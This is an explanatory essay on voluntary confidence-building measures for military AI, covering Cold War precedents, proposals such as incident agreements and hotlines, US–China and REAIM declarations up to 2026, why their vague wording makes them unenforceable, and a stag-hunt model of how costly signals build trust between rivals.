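# Why voluntary confidence-building measures for military AI do not bind states, and how mistrust between major powers weakens them

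## What confidence-building measures are and which have been proposed for military AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step states take to lower the risk of a war none of them wants, by sharing information, giving notice of what their forces are about to do, allowing observers or opening a line of communication. Examples include a direct line between two capitals and advance notice of a large military exercise. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the idea during the Cold War. Since about 2020 researchers, and more recently governments, have been trying to apply it to military AI, meaning the machine-learning and autonomous functions that armed forces use for tasks from logistics to targeting.

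Unlike arms control, CBMs do not limit a state's forces. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, describes arms control as agreements to forgo researching, building, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features and applications of them. A state that adopts a CBM can keep all its weapons and build more. It only shares information with its rival or makes itself easier to contact. CBMs also differ from the laws of war, which are binding rules on conduct in armed conflict, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. CBMs mostly operate before any conflict, when patrols meet and governments guess at one another's intentions.

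Confidence-building measures that limit what a state does can be hard to distinguish from small arms control agreements. Horowitz and Scharre include such limits in a list of four types of measure, taken from Marie-France Desjardins: communication, inspections, "rules of the road", and limits on military readiness and operations. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) likewise includes both "additive" measures, under which a state takes on a new practice, and "restrictive" ones, under which it gives up some behaviour or capability. Most of what governments have so far agreed on AI is additive, so the narrow sense of the term fits it well enough.

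Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are usually promises without legal force, but some are binding. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, for example, obliged its members to exchange military data. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), nevertheless treats voluntariness as part of the concept. According to Puscas, voluntariness has made CBMs harder to carry out and verify, but has at times also been the reason states joined at all.

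### Why rivals would warn each other

Two governments that disagree about nearly everything can still both fear a war that starts by mistake. Each knows what orders its own forces have, but the other can only guess. An army that announces a manoeuvre in advance loses some surprise, but it has little need for surprise unless it plans to attack. In return, its neighbour does not mobilise in alarm. This can work even if the two sides dislike each other and keep competing.

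The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed why such measures were needed. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum setting up a hotline between their leaders. According to Horowitz and Scharre, both governments accepted that war might come but wanted to be sure that it would start only by deliberate decision. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement extended the approach to warships. In 1975 the 35 states at the Helsinki Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe introduced the name "confidence-building measures" and agreed on the first multilateral ones. These provided for advance notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and let host states decide whether to invite observers.

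Eleven years later, in Stockholm, the same 35 states went much further. They lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops, doubled the warning time to 42 days and gave one another a right to inspect suspicious activity on the ground, which the host could not refuse within an agreed yearly quota. The Stockholm agreement was politically binding, meaning that governments made a firm promise but took on no duty under international law. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, still builds on it. The first inspections that a host had to accept came twenty-three years after the hotline, and AI measures should be judged with that interval in mind.

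CBMs have since spread to South Asia, Southeast Asia, outer space and cyberspace, with mixed results. India and China have had border CBMs since the 1990s, but their troops fought in the Himalayas in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably still kept the death toll down, since both armies mostly avoided firearms. They are less hopeful about cyberspace, where the United States, China and Russia have no clear common interest in how states behave, some governments prefer to stay unconstrained, and talks have not settled even basic definitions. It matters a great deal whether military AI resembles a troop manoeuvre or a cyber operation in this respect, and the answer is not obvious.

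### What could go wrong with military AI

Suppose two states claim the same shoal and each keeps an uncrewed patrol boat there. Jamming has cut both boats off from their operators, so nobody can call them back. The first boat's software steers it quickly towards an unfamiliar contact to identify it. The second boat's software, trained mostly on open-sea traffic, classes the approach as an attack and fires. The encounter takes a few seconds. The first state's ministers have footage of their boat burning and must decide whether the second state ordered the shot.

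This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis grows into a conflict that neither side intended. Several distinct failures contribute to it. One occurs well before the encounter, in test and evaluation, the procedures a military uses to check that a system works as intended before fielding it. The second boat's makers cut those procedures short. Horowitz and Scharre expect competition to lead militaries to do the same, because a state that fears its rival will field AI first may field its own early, which gives the rival the same reason to hurry. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its safety make another feel less safe. Horowitz and Scharre draw their evidence from historical analogies. Competitive pressure may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War, and in the Second, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jets,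 ballistic missiles and helicopters that matured only after the war. They also acknowledge that militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that work.

Speed would remain a problem even if both boats had passed every test. Chinese writers have described a battlefield "singularity" and American ones "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Two systems that each behave as designed can also interact in ways that neither designer foresaw, as trading algorithms have done in financial markets. A human captain with orders to defend the shoal but not start a war can hesitate, radio for advice or back off. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that no AI system understood an instruction of that sort. Language models now handle such instructions routinely, but it is much less clear that they would weigh one as a cautious officer would in a crisis unlike anything in their training.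 If a boat fires within seconds, people have no time to check its judgment.

A government may also struggle to tell whether a person or a machine caused a military incident. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, illustrates this with a case from 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew held to the first reading. The commander of a second American ship nearby had judged the aircraft to be civilian but kept quiet because he thought Aegis was better at identifying aircraft than he was. Investigators with full access to the ship's records had to divide the blame between the system,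 an aggressive captain and the commander who kept quiet. A foreign government with an hour to respond would be less able to work out the cause.

It remains uncertain how likely military AI is to cause escalation. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to have provoked more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. That is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but it comes from a war already under way, and the worry about AI escalation mostly concerns states that are still at peace. Puscas gives the example of a drone that strays across a border, which is a nuisance in quiet times but could be taken for the start of hostilities when tensions are high.

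### The proposals, by what they ask of a state

The least a state can do is make a public declaration. It can publish principles, as the US Defense Department did in early 2020 when it committed to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It can also stress publicly that it tests AI before fielding it, or join other states in a code of conduct. Horowitz and Scharre see a benefit in such declarations because officials who want more caution can cite them within their own ministry. They also see two dangers. If a government plainly ignores its declaration, it discredits both itself and the norm. And if a state holds back because it trusts a code, it is exposed when its rival cheats. They consider this second risk greater for democracies, whose bureaucracies tend to make them comply.

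Some proposed declarations are more specific. For example, a state could announce that its autonomous vessels fire only when fired upon. If both sides at the shoal had done this and programmed their boats to match, the second boat would not have fired. States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. This would help most in disputed areas, but a state that stayed out of one might appear to be giving up its claim.

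Two other proposals would require a human to decide on every nuclear launch and bar states from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. By Horowitz and Scharre's own definition, these look more like arms control than CBMs, since a state would be giving up an application of a weapon. A serious argument against the first is that a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want retaliation to be automatic, which was the purpose of the Soviet system Perimeter. Without that assurance, it might be readier to launch on an ambiguous warning. However, a state that followed the launch rule would lose little if a rival cheated, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep a human in charge.

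Sharing knowledge about testing and safety requires more of states. A military could describe how it tests AI without revealing what its systems can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, promoting the practice abroad while keeping its own reviews private. States could also work towards common testing standards or fund joint civilian research on AI safety, for which Horowitz and Scharre offer the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz space mission as a model. If these measures succeed, however, they also make a rival's weapons more reliable. Before sharing much, each state would have to decide whether that is worse for it than facing unreliable ones.

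The Berkeley–OpenAI workshop added measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which private companies mostly build. One is the system card, which describes a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. If a government had already disclosed a fault, its claim that an incident came from a malfunction would be easier to believe. But outsiders can seldom check whether a card is accurate, and Shoker and colleagues note that adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models do. The workshop also proposed a shared database of security incidents, but didn't settle what would count as an incident. Participants further suggested marking AI-generated images and text so that a forged video of a leader does less harm in a crisis, though such marks are fairly easy to remove.

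Other proposed measures involve talks and joint exercises. Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments, commit nobody, so they carry almost no risk but can achieve only limited results. Talks between militaries can deal with actual deployments. The workshop's participants also wanted table-top exercises, in which officials from rival states play through an imaginary crisis, and joint red teaming, in which they probe a model together for dangerous behaviour. The participants acknowledged that even a simulation can be hard to arrange where trust is low.

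Of the proposed measures, notification is the most directly relevant to the shoal. A hotline would let the first capital ask what had happened. Horowitz and Scharre's best-known proposal, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", would add rules on how uncrewed craft behave near each other, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and a channel for questions. Puscas uses it as a template. The great advantage of such an agreement is that other navies can observe a boat's behaviour, though not its code. Its rules would also need to suit the technology. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to hold submarines to the old law on capturing merchant ships, which required them to surface and so become easy targets, and the rules collapsed in the First World War. A related suggestion is to mark vessels, by lights or radio signal, with their degree of autonomy. That helps only if states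 have good reason to mark them truthfully and the other side reads the mark correctly. Horowitz and Scharre observe that even operators have misunderstood their own automated systems.

Inspection is the least developed part of the proposals. Desjardins's list includes it, and Stockholm showed that rivals could accept it, but the CNAS paper contains no scheme for inspecting military AI. The workshop came closest, suggesting that states that accept monitoring might get access to shared data and testing facilities. Its participants doubted that this would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of data, and thought that some states' fear of losing out could make intrusive monitoring unachievable in the near term. Software is also harder to inspect than tanks because foreign officers can see and count very little of it.

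### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Governments have adopted the least demanding of these measures, and declarations are the most advanced. NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. In 2023 the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, whose signatories first met in March 2024. Separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced non-binding texts in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña.

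The record between the United States and China is shorter and more recent. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi reopened talks between their militaries and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. A year later they affirmed, in one sentence, the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A broader statement may have followed in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would cover much more than nuclear launch, but "involved" could mean anything from firing each shot to having approved the patrol a week earlier. An official's remark in an interview is also a weak basis for a commitment.

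Notification has so far only been announced. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments said in parallel statements that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, sets the statements side by side; the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the arrangement as a CBM rather than arms control because it would not restrain either country's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published in The Straits Times before the November meeting, the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, which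 would take it slightly into the second tier of the menu.

In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had spoken of serious incidents involving either side's models, which suggests a runaway commercial system at least as much as a naval drone. It is unclear whether the shooting at the shoal would qualify, and no public report by early December showed the channel in operation.

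The more demanding proposals have not been implemented. These include the autonomous incidents agreement, markings for uncrewed craft, zones closed to them, system cards for military models, red teaming between rivals and any form of inspection. Arms control has not made up for their absence. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a decision to keep talking, after opposition from the United States, Russia and others had weakened the text and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

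## Why the commitments are written so that they cannot be enforced

Nobody can enforce the declarations that governments have so far made on military AI. A commitment is enforceable if it is precise enough for others to judge whether a state has kept it, if they can detect a breach, and if a breach has consequences. This does not require a court or an international police force. The United States and the Soviet Union had neither above them when they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, but they could still enforce the agreement. The treaty set how many launchers each side could keep, and each could check the other by satellite and abandon its own limits if the other broke them. The texts on military AI have almost none of these features, and there are good reasons to think that governments wanted it that way.

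### The parts of an enforceable promise

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) assesses how closely an agreement resembles law by its obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be strong on one and weak on another.

Obligation means that a promise binds the state in law, so the state cannot drop it merely because its preferences have changed. If it breaks the promise, even unintentionally, it owes reparation, and the injured state may retaliate in proportion. Inconvenience is no defence, so the two governments also have to argue about the text and the facts. A state that holds only a political promise can protest and apply pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues conceded that more research was needed on whether legal obligation makes much difference in practice, at least where no court is involved.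 They took how carefully governments word their agreements as a sign that governments believe it does.

According to a State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a document creates legal duties if its language shows that the parties intended it to, whatever its title. NOAA's *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, written for staff of the US oceans and weather agency, lists "shall", "will", "agree" and "commit" as words that may indicate an intention to be bound, and "plan to", "intend", "expect" and "should" as words that may indicate the opposite.

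Precision means that a rule leaves little doubt about what it requires. A speed limit is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. Vague standards can work in national law because courts decide case by case what they require. Few courts have authority over states, so governments usually decide for themselves what a vague international norm requires of them. The least precise commitments on the scale that Abbott and colleagues use are so loose that nobody can determine whether a state is complying.

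Delegation means giving a third party the authority to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. The strongest form is a court whose rulings bind the parties, and one of the weakest is a regular meeting where they talk.

A vague text gains little from being legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were general exhortations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which introduced the first multilateral CBMs, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The US–Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise but delegated almost no authority to third parties, so a promise can evidently work without an outside judge if the parties can check compliance themselves.

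The list must also include detection and the consequences of a breach, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition. The political scientist Charles Lipson gives the fullest account of those consequences in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). He argues that a state that signs a treaty visibly stakes its reputation on keeping it, and that a reputation for breaking promises makes the next agreement harder to get. But a breach that nobody sees does no such damage. If the terms are vague enough for a state to dispute the breach, it may lose little by breaking them, even if it cares a good deal about its reputation.

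### What the three texts commit states to

The table applies these tests to the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), to *Pathways to Action* (2026) from REAIM's A Coruña summit, and to the sentence on nuclear weapons in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

| | Political Declaration | REAIM *Pathways to Action* | Biden–Xi sentence |
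|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Political only: states "should ensure" and "should take" steps; endorsers "will" implement them | Political only: an invitation to "promote", "consider" and "encourage" | Political only: the leaders "affirmed the need" |
| Precision | Low: "appropriate", "rigorous", "proactive" | Low: "as appropriate", "where feasible" | One narrow subject, but no definition of "human control" |
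| Delegation | None; endorsers "pursue continued discussions" | None; later summit hosts are to "build on these efforts" | None |
| Detection of a breach | Endorsers "release appropriate information" | Sharing "where consistent with national security" | None |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation, if others notice and agree that it was a breach | The same | The same |

The Political Declaration says endorsing states "will" implement its listed measures, and "will" is on the binding side of the NOAA list, but each measure is only something states "should" do. Governments endorse the text without ratifying it, and it has no clause on entry into force. The word "must" appears only where the Declaration restates that military AI has to comply with international law, which is true whether or not a state endorses the Declaration. Readers can easily miss how soft this language is. AGORA's *Political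 Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI governance documents, summarizes the Declaration as one that "requires" legal compliance and "mandates" testing.

The Declaration's testing clause says that states should ensure that military AI undergoes "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within its "well-defined uses" and throughout its life. If the owner of the patrol boat that fired at the shoal after training mostly on open-sea traffic had endorsed the Declaration, the government that lost its own boat could accuse the owner of breaking this clause. The owner could reply that it ran two thousand hours of trials and that its engineers judged them appropriate. The accuser could object that none took place near a reef with foreign craft manoeuvring close by. But the clause covers testing within the boat's defined uses,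 which the owner chose. If the defined use was "maritime patrol", open-sea trials arguably fit it.

To get any further, the accuser would need the test records. Under another clause, states should make their methods and documentation transparent and auditable, but only to their own defence personnel. Endorsers promise to publish "appropriate" information about how they carry out the Declaration, but each government decides what is appropriate. Even if the owner handed over all its records, the accuser would have no pass mark to judge them by, and there is no body to apply one. A navy that had tested its boat with great care would be equally unable to prove that it had complied, because the Declaration sets no definite standard.

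States could write a clause specific enough that they could be caught breaking it. For example, they could agree not to send an armed uncrewed boat within five miles of a foreign vessel until the boat had completed 500 hours of trials in crowded waters, and to give the logs to a joint commission within thirty days of any shooting. An admiral would object because a rival could learn from the logs which kinds of traffic confuse the boat. The trials would also no longer show how the boat behaves after its next software update.

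Spain, which hosted the 2026 summit, wanted to get closer to this kind of detail. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* describes the aim as "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to turn earlier principles into tangible measures. On testing, *Pathways to Action* goes further than the Declaration. It covers procurement rules, certification, and tying each system to the uses for which it was tested. It also recommends audit trails and incident reporting, which are the records an investigator would want. However, certification applies "where appropriate", and nothing obliges a government to show the records to another.

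The international part of the REAIM text is weaker. It is an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", including companies and universities, to undertake CBMs "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". Visits to facilities are to be explored "where feasible and consistent with national security". For crises, the measure is "considering crisis-communication arrangements", so a state could consider a hotline, decide against it, and still have fully carried out the measure.

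The Biden–Xi sentence, on keeping nuclear decisions under human control, is narrower, but the leaders only "affirmed the need" for such control, which is not quite a promise. Neither leader is reported as saying that his country keeps a human in control now, or as promising that it will. Each government also issued its own account of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) refers to human control "instead of AI", which makes the contrast with machines explicit but leaves "control" undefined. A president with five minutes to approve a strike that software recommended, in response to a warning that software raised, would arguably still be in control. Outsiders also have little hope of checking whether a human is in control, since governments guard few things more closely than their nuclear command systems.

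The American side claimed little more than this. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls the sentence an agreement and a foundation for later work, but says he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. If so, both governments gave up very little by agreeing to it, which makes it easier to keep but weaker evidence of what either would do under pressure. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would implement it, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not."

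### Why governments prefer it

The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, because doing so makes their promises less believable. Part of the puzzle goes away if one separates the decision to make a text legally binding from the decision about how exactly to word it. A government can choose a non-binding text and still be exact. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 had no legal force, but it set thresholds in troops and days. Abbott and colleagues give the example of Agenda 21, a long UN programme on environment and development from 1992, which was remarkably detailed but clearly not meant to bind anyone.

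The usual reasons for avoiding treaties explain the non-binding form quite well. Treaties are slow. Lipson cites figures showing that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than three. Negotiators spent seven years on SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and then failed to win ratification in the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Biden met Xi two months before leaving office, which left him enough time to agree to a sentence but not to get a treaty negotiated and ratified. Without ratification, however, a successor inherits a much weaker commitment.

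The Political Declaration is also easier to leave than most arms control treaties, which let a state withdraw only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that loses interest in the Declaration can stop carrying it out without telling anyone.

Changing technology is a better reason to avoid a treaty on AI than it was on missiles. Lipson argues that nuclear arms control, unlike so much other diplomacy, nearly always took treaty form because the weapons took years to build and deploy, and surveillance made new programmes visible. Negotiators could therefore limit a treaty to known weapons and a fixed number of years, and be fairly sure that neither side would gain an unforeseen advantage in that time. With military software, a navy can change how a boat behaves overnight without changing how it looks. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the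 EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, reports that experts think AI is developing faster than governments can write and adopt policies for it. But this is an argument for a text that states can revise often, and a politically binding document with exact annual targets would serve that purpose as well as a vague one.

The vagueness has more to do with rivalry between states. Romansky describes governments as unwilling to restrict themselves while competitors stay free, and as more secretive because AI could matter so much in war. An exact rule would force an honest state to comply without knowing whether its rival did. Under a vague rule, that state could test a little less or deploy a little sooner whenever it grew suspicious, without having to admit to a breach. For a government that expects to be cheated, this freedom may be the main attraction. But its rivals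 have the same freedom, and it can suspect them of using it.

Bargaining among many states weakens a text further. Where every member must agree, the most reluctant one can limit what the text commits them to. The CNAS paper by Horowitz and Scharre cites the regional forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, where the consensus rule makes it hard to turn dialogue into policy on contested questions. Opponents also weakened the text at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Governments can sometimes bypass an objector by using a less binding instrument. Members of the European Community once adopted a social charter outside the normal procedure, and in less binding form, because Britain would have vetoed it.

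The need for consensus explains less about the Political Declaration and REAIM, since states can endorse either text or stay out. But a host that wants many endorsers still has a reason to soften the wording. In Spain's case, this did not bring in the United States, China or Russia, none of which is listed as an endorser in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

The lack of any body to judge compliance probably reflects the interests of strong states in particular. Koremenos (2014) quotes the legal scholar Cogan, who holds that informal agreements let governments distribute authority according to power when they could not openly admit to doing so. A great power can use its full influence in an open-ended discussion, whereas a tribunal would treat it as one party among others.

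### The case for loose promises

Informal agreements can still be useful. One ended the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lipson recounts that Khrushchev proposed terms in a letter on 26 October 1962 and Kennedy accepted them the next day. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would pledge not to invade. The United States also agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy, but only orally, because it did not want its allies to see that part of the deal. A treaty would have taken too long to negotiate and ratify, and a public text would have had to leave out the missiles in Turkey and Italy.

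SALT II is perhaps the better precedent for AI, since it concerned weapons programmes over several years. The United States never ratified it, but in 1981 the State Department announced that Washington would not undercut the treaty if Moscow did the same. This informal restraint outlasted the date on which the treaty would have expired. The restraint was far from perfect, and in 1985 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the terms by testing and moving towards deploying the SS-X-25, a second new type of intercontinental missile when SALT II allowed only one. He could make that accusation because the text was exact and the tests were visible. Nobody could make a comparable accusation under the Declaration's testing clause. SALT II is therefore good evidence that a commitment can restrain states without being ratified, but it does not show that a commitment without detailed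 terms can do so.

Vague norms can still affect behavior. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 would change nothing. Similarly, an exact minimum of testing hours might become the most that a ministry will pay for, whereas a requirement for "rigorous" testing would let a cautious engineer argue for more. Vague commitments may also become more precise or binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an aspiration when the UN adopted it in 1948, and a covenant with binding duties followed in 1966. The 1985 ozone convention was a treaty from the start, but it gained precise rules within two years.

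Horowitz and Scharre argue that low-cost CBMs, such as talks and general statements, can be building blocks for more substantial agreements and have some value even if nothing follows. A statement by like-minded countries can spread norms even if the major rivals do not join. Experts who meet in unofficial dialogues may later enter government and take what they learned with them. Sullivan defended the nuclear sentence on similar grounds, saying "you need to start somewhere". Critics of soft agreements also tend to overlook Lipson's point that informal promises raise expectations less than treaties do, so they are less likely to dupe a trusting partner. For example, a navy that knows the testing clause is unenforceable will not lower its guard because of it.

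People state these claims more confidently than the evidence supports. Koremenos wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the claims by Lipson and others that some cooperation is best left informal. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that the code of conduct they propose might, if it is broad, reduce the momentum for wider cooperation, because governments can point to it as work already done. Trying to make the code specific could mean a quarrel over details that ends the whole effort or leads states to start rival negotiations. They think that something like this has happened with cyber operations, where several parallel processes have produced little.

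A vague text can also mislead. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a Basic Principles Agreement meant to set out how the superpowers would conduct their relations. According to Lipson, it was ambiguous and wrongly suggested that Washington accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence and of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called these elements a "pseudoagreement". "Human control" could become another pseudoagreement if each government thinks the other has ruled out something that the other is actually building.

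The building-block argument holds only if later texts are more specific than earlier ones. REAIM's texts have become more specific about testing inside each country, but much less so about what rivals owe each other. Three years after the first REAIM summit, its participants had produced only an invitation to consider "crisis-communication arrangements". The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline memorandum eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, although the crisis had just frightened them and only two governments had to agree.

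## How mistrust makes a rival's assurances hard to believe

Nobody can enforce the declarations on military AI, so a government that relies on one has to trust its rival to keep it. That can be hard even when both governments are sincere.

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic explanation, starting with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but he will go for the rabbit if he expects somebody else to. He can expect that without thinking badly of anyone, because another hunter may leave for fear that a third will.

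States are in a worse position than the hunters. A government content with its borders cannot bind its successors to stay content, and because of the security dilemma its own defences can alarm its neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet, the British thought it was meant for use against them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked how vulnerable their own navy made German trade. Officials can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building and did not mention that both might leave the railway unbuilt.

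According to Jervis, the security dilemma is driven most strongly by each state's fear that it will hold back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

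Two states that would both rather hold back cannot convince each other just by saying so, for reasons Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Governments have private information about what their forces can do and what they would fight for, and by sharing it they could avoid wars that neither wants. But each also wants a good outcome for itself, so it may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the rival cannot prepare. In Fearon's model, one state can make an announcement about its interests, with no penalty for lying, before the other decides how much to take. If some announcement reliably led the other state to take less, the first state would make it whether or not it was true. The other state therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. Fearon was writing about threats, but the same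 problem applies to assurances, because a state with hostile plans would also like its rival to relax.

In Andrew Kydd's work, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a state does not know whether its rival is sincere or an opportunist. A sincere rival prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage, while an opportunist would rather exploit a partner that holds back. Trust is the probability the state assigns to the rival being sincere, whether or not it likes the rival.

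### A worked example

Two states that claim the same shoal are each developing armed autonomous patrol boats. Each can either restrain itself by keeping its boats in port until it has fully tested them, or race by sending them out early. The table gives the value of each outcome to a sincere state. The numbers are invented, but they follow the order of preferences in the stag hunt.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
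|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

If the state estimates that the rival will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

Suppose a sincere state starts by putting the probability that its rival is sincere at 0.5, and assume for now that sincere rivals restrain themselves and opportunists race. The state will race. If the rival is also sincere and equally unsure, it will race too, and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had shown restraint.

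Now the rival signs a declaration promising careful testing. Sincere states always sign such declarations, and opportunists sign 90 percent of the time because they give up so little by signing. Out of 200 possible rivals, half of them sincere, 100 sincere ones and 90 opportunists would sign. The chance that a signatory is sincere is therefore 100 in 190, or about 0.53. This is up from 0.5, but the state will still race. Raising the chance above 2/3 would take seven such declarations, and only if each were an independent test of the rival's sincerity. In practice, an opportunist that has signed one will probably sign the next.

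A costly signal is more convincing. Suppose that 90 percent of sincere states would send it but only 20 percent of opportunists. Then 90 sincere rivals and 20 opportunists out of the 200 would send it, and the probability that a rival that sends it is sincere rises to 90 in 110, or 0.82. This is high enough for the state to restrain itself. If a rival does not send the signal, the probability that it is sincere falls to 0.11, so the state would wrongly distrust the tenth of sincere states that had some other reason not to send it.

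The effect of a costly signal depends heavily on the state's starting belief. If that belief is 0.3, the same signal raises it only to 0.66, just short of the level the state needs, so its decision does not change.

The other way to get restraint is to make it less dangerous. For example, the state might be able to spot the rival's boats leaving port early enough to send out its own, so that restraint with a cheating partner is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 1/3. A state that starts with *p* at 0.5 will then restrain itself without any declaration or signal.

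The example optimistically assumes that sincere rivals restrain themselves. A sincere rival has doubts of its own, and it will also race if it puts the other side's chance of restraint at 0.5. Both sides therefore need to send a costly signal, and each needs to know that the other has believed it. The example also gives the state exact percentages for how opportunists behave. A real government has to guess them, and a very suspicious one may assume that an opportunist would copy any signal.

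If the state itself were in a prisoner's dilemma, it would value racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. It would then race even if it were certain that the rival would not, because racing gives it a better outcome whatever the rival does. Early warning would not change this, because restraint against a racing rival would be worth 1.5, still less than the 2 from racing. The state would restrain itself only if something reduced the gain from cheating. Jervis points out that repetition can do this, since a state that expects to meet the same rival indefinitely has future cooperation to lose.

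### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act that requires a greater sacrifice than a state with hostile aims would accept. A large sacrifice is not enough, because the act has to deter opportunists more than it deters sincere states. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

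Kydd's model has two rounds. In the first, the two states face a lower-stakes version of the choice they will face in the second. An opportunist that holds back in the first round gives up a gain now in the hope of a larger one later, while a sincere state that holds back risks being cheated. If the first-round stakes are too low, opportunists will hold back too, and if the stakes are too high, sincere states will not risk it.

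The payoffs above determine how large the trial should be, if an opportunist has the same payoffs with the 4 and the 3 swapped. When each side's trust starts at 0.5, the stakes in the trial have to be between two-thirds and twice those in the main issue. At 0.2, they have to be between 22 and 29 percent of the main stakes, and at 0.1 between 10.5 and 11.8 percent. A suitable trial always exists in this example, which fits Kydd's claim, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the less the two sides trust each other, the more precisely they have to judge the size of the trial.

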